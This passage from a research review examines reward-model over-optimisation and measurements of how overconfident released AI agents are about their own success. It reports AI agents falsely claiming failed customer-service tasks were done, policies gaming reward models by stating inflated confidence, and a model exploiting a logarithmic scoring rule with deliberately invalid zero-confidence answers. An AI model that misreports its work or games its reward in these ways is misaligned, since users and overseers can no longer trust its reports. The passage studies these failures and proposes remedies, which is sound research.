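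Eisenstein and colleagues obtained less encouraging results with human preference data. They trained five language models from scratch, differing only in random seed, and built five reward models from each. Ensembles of reward models built from different language models worked better than ensembles built from the same one. When the largest reward models picked the best of several summaries, a separate evaluator preferred that summary to the starting policy's 85.3% of the time for a single reward model, 87.3% for an ensemble built from the same language model and 90% for an ensemble built from different ones.

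Pessimism added little to the benefit of using an ensemble. The plain average of the scores was usually the best rule or close to it, and taking the lowest score was generally worse. Slightly pessimistic rules beat the average only for the smaller reward models on one summarising task. Much of the benefit may therefore come from averaging out independent errors, which requires no pessimism. Pessimism seems to matter more when labels are poor or reward models are weak.

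No rule for combining reward models' scores helps when all the models make the same mistake. After the assistant was trained for helpfulness, about half of its answers used a list format, compared with about 8% of the answers in the preference data. Training for good summaries doubled their length, and training for factual accuracy produced short summaries with fewer numbers in them. Every reward model in the ensemble gave higher scores to these changes, so there was no disagreement to penalise. If every model scored confident wording too highly, combining their scores would not correct that either.

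Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove a result that explains this limit. As an ensemble grows, the gold reward from optimising its average score approaches the gold reward from optimising the average of all the reward models that the fitting process could have produced. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n models. A larger ensemble therefore approaches the best possible result if that long-run average is correct, but adding models does not remove any bias in the average.

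A developer can also make a single reward model pessimistic by using a cautious lower estimate of each score. Suppose a familiar response has an estimated quality of 0.60, give or take 0.05, and an unfamiliar one has 0.70, give or take 0.30. Subtracting the margins gives 0.55 and 0.40, so training favours the familiar response. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 proof by Banghua Zhu, Michael Jordan and Jiantao Jiao that a policy trained on the ordinary best-fitting reward model can fail where one trained on a pessimistic estimate succeeds, provided the data cover the relevant responses well enough.

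However, the unfamiliar response may really be better. If the policy avoids it, people never get to judge it, so the low estimate persists, as it does when a learner abandons a gamble after early bad luck. Ensembles also take more computing power, because every model must score every response, and training several language models from scratch takes far more computation than refitting one. Wolf and colleagues found that averaging small reward models from successive rounds worked no better than using the latest one alone. Averaging and worst-case scoring became competitive only with the larger reward models.

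Pessimism lowers uncertain scores, which corrects for any error that tends to raise them. One such error comes from selecting high-scoring responses, because some responses with uncertain scores are rated too high by chance. The success of pessimism therefore doesn't show that optimism caused the problem.

### What unequal learning could make worse

These results can all be explained without unequal learning. Selection explains why the proxy overestimates reward, unfamiliar responses explain most of the fall in gold reward, and over-optimisation occurs even when the policy learns nothing. Unequal learning could still worsen over-optimisation if it made some errors larger.

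The selection example gives a sense of how large the effect is. Suppose a developer fits a reward model to individual ratings with extra weight on high ones, which raises each response's score in proportion to the spread of its ratings. If this spread varies between responses and is unrelated to quality, the inflation adds a second source of error. Suppose this error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, half that of the ordinary error. The highest-scoring of 16 responses then scores 2.65 above the average instead of 2.50, while its true quality is 1.18 above the average instead of 1.25. The overstatement grows by about 18%, but true quality falls by only about 6%.

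Even this may overstate the effect. With the weights of 3 and 1 from the earlier joke example, the inflation is about 0.44 times the spread. For the inflation to have a standard deviation of 0.5, the spread would have to vary between responses slightly more than quality does. However, the damage could be much greater under strong optimisation, because the effect of any error on the best policy grows exponentially as the KL penalty loosens.

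The usual remedies would also work less well against it. If every model in an ensemble gives high ratings the same extra weight, they will all inflate the same responses, so averaging more of them will not help. New ratings in each round would fill gaps in the reward model's training data, but the refitted model would inflate divisive responses again. Of the remedies above, a penalty on the spread of people's ratings would suit the problem best, rather than the usual penalty on disagreement between models. It would be simpler to weight high and low ratings equally, or to use ordinary comparisons.

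Unequal weights in the policy's own training could do harm in another way. When scores are graded, extra weight on high ones can favour methods of answering whose scores vary over methods that score steadily, and some of the variable methods' best scores will be the reward model's largest errors. Doubling the weight of positive advantages could therefore make gold reward peak earlier, particularly if the errors are heavy-tailed. It might also have little effect, because developers already stop or restrain training before the worst errors dominate. The missing experiment described earlier could settle this if researchers used a gold model and compared the copies at equal proxy reward.

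## Measurements of what released models predict about their own success

Someone who gives an agent a task usually can't see its training reward, but can ask it how likely it is to succeed. Researchers have asked many released models this question and compared the answers with the results. The answers are nearly always too high, often by more than 20 percentage points.

### Coding agents before, during and after the work

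Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested three models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of demanding changes to real software projects. For each task, one agent wrote a patch, which counted as a success if it passed the benchmark's tests. Other agents running the same model estimated the chance of success. They could read the project's files but not run the tests. The table shows their average estimates as percentages.

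| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success | 35 | 22 | 27 |
| Estimate before the work | 70 | 99 | 64 |
| A quarter of the way through | 67 | 87 | 58 |
| Halfway | 63 | 80 | 37 |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47 | 67 | 17 |
| Estimate for the finished patch | 73 | 77 | 61 |
| Finished patch, when told to look for bugs | 61 | 62 | 47 |

The models were overconfident about finished patches by 34 to 55 points. Their estimates were also poor at separating working patches from failed ones. In random pairs of one working and one failed patch, GPT-5.2-Codex gave the working patch the higher estimate 58% of the time, Claude 55% and Gemini 51%, compared with 50% for guessing. Estimates made before the work were slightly better for all three models, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

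Confidence fell while the work was in progress, and three quarters of the way through, Claude was underconfident by 10 points. The drop was little help in predicting the outcome, because it was about as large on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed. Once the patch was complete, the estimates were high again. Whether a model counts as overconfident can therefore depend on the stage at which its confidence is measured.

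Kaddour and colleagues also describe the overconfidence as asymmetric. On failed tasks, 62% of the estimates were 70% or higher, whereas on successful tasks only 11% were below 30%. A model that gave a high estimate for every task, without learning anything from its past results, would produce the same pattern, so this isn't evidence of asymmetric learning.

Telling the reviewer to look for bugs lowered its average estimate by 12 to 15 points. In one task, the ordinary reviewer gave a plausible one-line addition an 85% chance of success. The reviewer told to look for bugs noticed that another function would still leave out the new field, and gave the patch 25%. The patch failed. For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, the instruction lowered estimates equally for good and bad patches, so rescaling the original estimates would have worked as well. Gemini's estimates fell by 18 points for failed patches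 and 5 for successful ones, and Claude's by 16 and 8, but there were so few successful patches that these differences could be due to chance. Looking for bugs also roughly doubled the cost of a review.

### Do models favour their own work?

A model might overrate its own patch because it recognises the style. Kaddour and colleagues tested this on 25 tasks by having GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini 3 Pro review each other's patches as well as their own.

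| Reviewer | Average estimate for GPT's patches | Average estimate for Gemini's patches |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 74% | 51% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91% | 72% |

GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini both rated GPT's patches higher than Gemini's, GPT by 23 points and Gemini by 19. GPT did succeed more often on the full set of 100 tasks, by 13 points. Both reviewers were overconfident about both sets of patches, so self-preference can't be the main cause of their overconfidence.

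### Nine contracts

None of these models had seen the results of its earlier attempts. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, ran three experiments, one of which showed models their own failures. That experiment is the closest test so far of whether a language model gives too little weight to bad news about itself.

In the first, baseline experiment, models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families estimated their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks, then attempted the tasks separately. Every model was overconfident, even though the prompt warned that a wrong prediction could lead to a very costly mistake. Most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. Overconfidence declined steadily from weaker to stronger Claude models but showed no trend in the other two families.

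In the second experiment, each model acted as a contractor. It received nine offers in a row, each to solve one Python task for $1, with a $1 penalty for a wrong solution. For each offer, it estimated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the program and was told whether the program passed. All of this stayed in the prompt for later offers.

The researchers chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them. They drew from 271 tasks that all the original models had solved and 193 that all had failed, and used every possible order of solvable and unsolvable tasks, which gives 512 sequences. A model that accepted every offer or declined every offer would break even on average. A model that predicted its own success perfectly would earn 50 cents per offer.

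After eight offers, every model's average estimate was still above 50%. GPT-4.1's estimates hardly changed, and it still earned about nothing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowered its estimates somewhat, and by the fifth offer it was accepting only about half the contracts, which raised its profits. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also learned to earn much more. General ability doesn't fully explain the difference, because Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models.

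The models that improved did so mostly by declining more often, and became only slightly better at telling which tasks they could solve. Barkan and colleagues found that each model's decisions closely matched a rule of accepting a contract when its estimated chance of success was above a threshold. The models were also risk-averse, so they wanted better than even odds. Suppose a model accepts only tasks that it thinks have more than an 80% chance of success. If its estimate for a typical task falls from 85% to 75%, it starts declining such tasks, although its estimate may still be 25 points too high. A model can therefore learn to act more cautiously while its stated estimates remain much too optimistic.

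### Is this discounting bad news?

Suppose a model starts by estimating its chance of success at 80%, accepts every contract and fails half of them. A learner with a learning rate of 0.2 for both good and bad surprises would lower its estimate to about 55% after eight results. If the model stays at 80%, it has not learned in this way, and there are at least two possible explanations. It may learn four times as much from success as from failure, so that its estimate would settle around 80%, or it may not learn from either.

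The individual sequences could distinguish these explanations, which the average estimates can't. With learning rates of 0.4 for successes and 0.1 for failures, an estimate of 80% would rise by 8 points after a success and fall by 8 after a failure. The equal-rate learner's estimate would rise by 4 points and fall by 16, and the estimate of a model that ignores its results wouldn't change. Barkan and colleagues don't report how estimates changed after each kind of result, though their design includes every order of solvable and unsolvable tasks. Researchers have fitted separate learning rates to language models in slot-machine experiments, but nobody seems to have done so for models' estimates of their own ability.

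Two features of the experiment complicate such a test. A model learns nothing about contracts it declines, and if it is even slightly good at choosing, it succeeds on more than half of those it accepts, so its observed success rate overstates its ability across all offers. The prompt also told models to take particular note of failures, because "this indicates that you were overconfident and should be more judicious". Models that lowered their estimates may partly have been following this instruction. The lack of change in GPT-4.1 is more striking because the instruction discouraged optimism.

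Barkan and colleagues also switched off extended reasoning in the first two experiments, because a reasoning model could have solved the whole task before giving its "prediction". The third experiment allowed reasoning and had ten models work on 499 software problems from SWE-bench Verified, giving a new estimate of their chance of success after every action. All were overconfident, and the reasoning models were no better than the others. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, but it also rose slowly on tasks they went on to fail.

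This is the opposite of the falling confidence that Kaddour and colleagues found. The studies used different tasks and mostly different models, but they also differed in who gave the estimate. In Barkan's experiment, the agent doing the work judged its own progress, while in Kaddour's, a separate agent made the estimate after reading the record of the work so far. A separate agent may be more doubtful about unfinished work than the agent doing it, though nobody has tested this with everything else held equal.

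### Newer agents

In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) measured overconfidence in three newer models that work through a computer's command line: the large GLM-5.2, with 744 billion parameters; the small Qwen3.5-9B; and Tmax-9B, a version of Qwen3.5-9B with further training for this kind of work. Each model estimated its chance of success five times from the task description alone. The researchers averaged these estimates and compared them with the results of up to 32 attempts per task on two benchmarks, TBLite and the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1.

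| Model | TBLite: actual | TBLite: predicted | Terminal-Bench: actual | Terminal-Bench: predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 86% | 62% | 77% |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 77% | 32% | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 80% | 22% | 63% |

The strongest model was the least overconfident, but mainly because it succeeded more often. On TBLite, the three predictions were within 9 points of one another, while actual success varied by 31 points. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 then succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

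The two small models give a rare comparison of an agent before and after further training, which raised its success rate without raising its estimates of its own success. On TBLite, overconfidence fell from 38 points to 22, and 13 of those 16 points came from higher success rather than lower estimates. On Terminal-Bench, estimates fell by about 7 points while success rose by about 10.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also reports overconfidence in GPT-5.1, whose stated confidence was above its success rate on all five benchmarks and with all three ways of asking. The average gap ranged from 24 to 66 points.

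An agent can also overrate its work without giving a number, by reporting a failed task as done. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) analyses 9,876 attempts at simulated customer-service tasks by models from eight families. Agents wrongly reported success in 44% to 52% of failures when only they could act on the system, but in 3% of failures when a simulated customer could check the result. The kinds of task also differed, so checking may not explain the whole gap. But the size of the gap suggests that these reports depend heavily on the situation and don't simply express an agent's fixed belief about the quality of its work.

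Persistence with a weak idea is harder to interpret. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) lists overconfidence in weak hypotheses among the failings of agents that try to do AI research. The agents tended to settle early on one approach and then try small variations of it. Either an inflated estimate of the approach or a habit of repeating choices could cause this, as in the human experiments.

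### Estimates of other people's chances

If reward training made models generally optimistic, they might also overestimate other people's chances. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, gave 16 models 60 short scenarios, such as someone taking an exam. They asked for the probability of the good outcome and, separately, for the probability of the bad one. The two should add up to 100%. Their score for each scenario is

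P(good outcome) + P(bad outcome) − 100

and they call a positive score optimistic. Fourteen models had positive averages, from 4.2 to 16.6. Only Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7) had negative ones.

However, this formula treats good and bad outcomes the same way. Answers of 80% for passing and 30% for failing give a score of 10, and swapping the two answers gives the same score. A model that gives every student an 80% chance of passing and a 20% chance of failing scores zero, no matter how weak the students are. GPT-5.4-mini's answers averaged about 57% for good outcomes and 56% for bad ones, which Cho and Koshiyama describe as inflation of both rather than optimism.

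The score seems to measure a tendency to give a high probability to whatever outcome the question names. That tendency could still matter for overconfidence, because most studies ask models how likely they are to *succeed*. A model that inflates the probability of any named outcome would look overconfident on that question, but it might look underconfident if researchers asked how likely it was to fail. Researchers could easily check for this by asking both questions about the same task.

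The most useful part of the study compares models before and after post-training, the stage that includes reward training. Post-training lowered the score in all five Qwen pairs, by 5.6 to 16.2 points, and raised it in all four Llama pairs, by 15.2 to 40.9 points. The score rose by 53.5 points in the one pair from Google's Gemma family and fell by 2.8 points in the one pair from Mistral.

These results don't isolate the effect of reward, because post-training also includes imitation of example answers, and only about 60% of the answers from the two larger Llama base models were in a usable format. But the consistent fall in the Qwen models would be hard to explain if reward training always pushed probabilities up. Cho and Koshiyama propose, as a hypothesis to test, that the families differ because Qwen's developers rewarded truthfulness more and Llama's rewarded helpfulness more.

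### Reward models that prefer confidence

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) identified a way for reward training to produce overconfidence. They added confidence scores to responses from a standard test of reward models. In one condition, they compared two copies of the same response, one ending with a random confidence score from 7 to 10 and the other with a score from 0 to 3. The reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with the higher confidence score, whether the response was good or bad.

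A policy trained on these scores can get higher reward by stating high confidence, whether or not it is right. It can therefore learn to overclaim even if the algorithm weights good and bad feedback equally. This is a case of over-optimisation in which the reward model's error is to score confident answers too highly. The reward models may have learned this preference from human annotators, who may find confident answers more convincing.

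The researchers' training runs allow a direct test of this route. In one run, they trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on ordinary prompts. In another, a quarter of the single-turn prompts also asked for a confidence score, so the reward model's preference could affect the confidence the policy learned to state. They measured calibration error by grouping answers by stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy, regardless of which was higher. On a set of common-sense questions answered without written reasoning, the error was 17% after ordinary training and 22% after training that included requests for confidence. Accuracy was about the same (76% and 77%). If nearly all the error was overconfidence, average stated confidence rose from about 94% to almost 100%.

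In Leng and colleagues' results for the Llama model, calibration error was lower after ordinary reward training than before it in 9 of 12 comparisons. These results don't support their statement that such training made calibration worse. The main reason for the fall may be that accuracy improved. On school mathematics problems with written reasoning, accuracy rose from 55% to 74% and calibration error fell from 44% to 26%. These figures imply that stated confidence stayed close to 100%. As with Tmax-9B, the model became less overconfident because its accuracy rose.

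They propose two remedies. The first fine-tunes the reward model to prefer high confidence on good responses and low confidence on bad ones. The second leaves the reward model alone and changes how training uses its scores. It removes the confidence statement, scores the remaining response, and compares that score *r* with a running average *m* of recent scores. With stated confidence *s* on a scale from 0 to 1, the final reward is

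*r* + 2(*r* − *m*)(*s* − 0.5)

Suppose the running average is 1.0. A response that scores 1.5 gets a reward of 1.9 if its stated confidence is 0.9, but only 1.1 if its stated confidence is 0.1. A response that scores 0.5 gets a reward of only 0.1 at the higher confidence, but 0.9 at the lower. On the common-sense questions, this method reduced calibration error from 17% to under 5% without lowering accuracy.

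However, the reward is linear in *s*, so the best policy is to state full confidence when the expected score is above average and zero confidence when it is below. An intermediate value such as 70% never gives a higher reward. The remedy therefore rewards a model for predicting whether its score will be above average, but not for reporting how likely that is.

### Rewarding accurate estimates

An automatic check avoids the reward model's bias towards confident answers, but it normally doesn't reward accurate confidence either. A failed answer gets the same reward whether the model's stated chance of success was 95% or 40%. Such training therefore doesn't push stated confidence up, but it also doesn't correct a model that already overstates its chances.

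Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a penalty for inaccurate confidence. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out, the model states a probability *q* along with its answer, and the reward is

*c* − (*q* − *c*)²

where *c* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of how good a probability forecast is. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right. If it says 60%, its average reward is 0.36. If it says 90%, a correct answer earns 0.99 but a wrong one costs 0.81, so the average falls to 0.27. Saying 30% also gives 0.27. The honest figure is always best.

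With honest estimates, the average reward is the square of the probability of being right, so the model still gains by getting better at the task. Not every scoring rule that rewards honesty preserves this incentive. If the penalty used logarithms instead, as in many forecasting contests, a model that is right 34% of the time and says so would average about −0.30. It could do better by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating a confidence of zero, which earns 0. Honest attempts would average more than that only when the model is right more than about 65% of the time.

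Damani and colleagues saw this happen in a toy prediction task. With the logarithmic penalty, the model soon gave an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time, which resulted in perfect calibration and zero accuracy. With the Brier penalty, it was right 34.4% of the time, with a calibration error of only 2%.

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) similarly applies a Brier-type reward to agents doing simulated household tasks. Before this training, a small Qwen agent succeeded on about 20% of tasks. When the researchers always took its most likely output, it put its chance of success at 50% at the start of each of 64 test tasks. That is about 30 points too high, but an agent that always gives the same number may not have judged the tasks.

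This work also notes that failed attempts by such agents tend to last longer than successful ones, so a signal that merely counts steps can appear to predict failure. The fairest test therefore uses the estimate an agent gives before its first step.

### Causes that look the same from outside

The text that models learn from before reward training is one of several other things that could raise stated confidence. People may write up their successful repairs more often than their abandoned ones, and a model that imitates such text could learn that attempts usually work. The *OptimismBench* results give this explanation limited support. Some Qwen models already scored about 15 before post-training, but most of the Llama base models had negative scores. Training text also can't contain the success rate of a model that didn't yet exist, so a model has little evidence for judging its own ability.

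Seeing finished work may also make a reviewer more confident in it. In one task from Kaddour and colleagues, an agent estimated a 45% chance of success before the work began, because a necessary detail would be hard to find. Another agent running the same model estimated 82% after seeing a plausible patch, but the patch failed. This effect can't explain most of the overconfidence, because average estimates before the work were about as high as those for finished patches, and Gemini's were higher before the work than after it. The models that Suvarna and colleagues tested were also overconfident when given only a task description.

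The tests could be part of the cause of this overestimation. A benchmark may reject a patch over a requirement that the task description doesn't mention, and developers often choose benchmark tasks because current models fail them. A model that judges such a task by its description would tend to overestimate its chances. Generating several patches and keeping the one with the highest rating adds to the problem.

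Under the resting-point formula, unequal learning would leave a more specific pattern, in which a model's stated odds of success are a fixed multiple of its true odds. The terminal results fit this surprisingly well. GLM-5.2's stated odds were 2.3 times its true odds on one benchmark and 2.1 times on the other. The ratio was 2.7 on both for Tmax-9B, and 5.5 and 6.1 for Qwen3.5-9B. But any steady tendency to overstate the odds would produce the same pattern, whatever its cause. Averages over tasks of different difficulty are also only a rough guide to such a ratio.

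The ratio also depends on how and when the model is asked. For Gemini 3 Pro, it was about 350 before the work began, 12 when the model reviewed finished patches, and 6 when it was prompted to look for bugs. If the model's estimates came from a stored value that training had inflated by a fixed ratio, the wording and timing of the question should matter much less.

Good calibration wouldn't rule out unequal learning either. A developer could weight successes more heavily in one stage of training and correct the model's stated estimates in a later one. Extra weight on successes can also narrow a policy without raising any estimate of reward, so a model trained that way might never have overestimated its own success. Released models differ in their training text, reward models, checks and prompts at once, and developers rarely release two versions that differ only in how training weighted success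 and failure.
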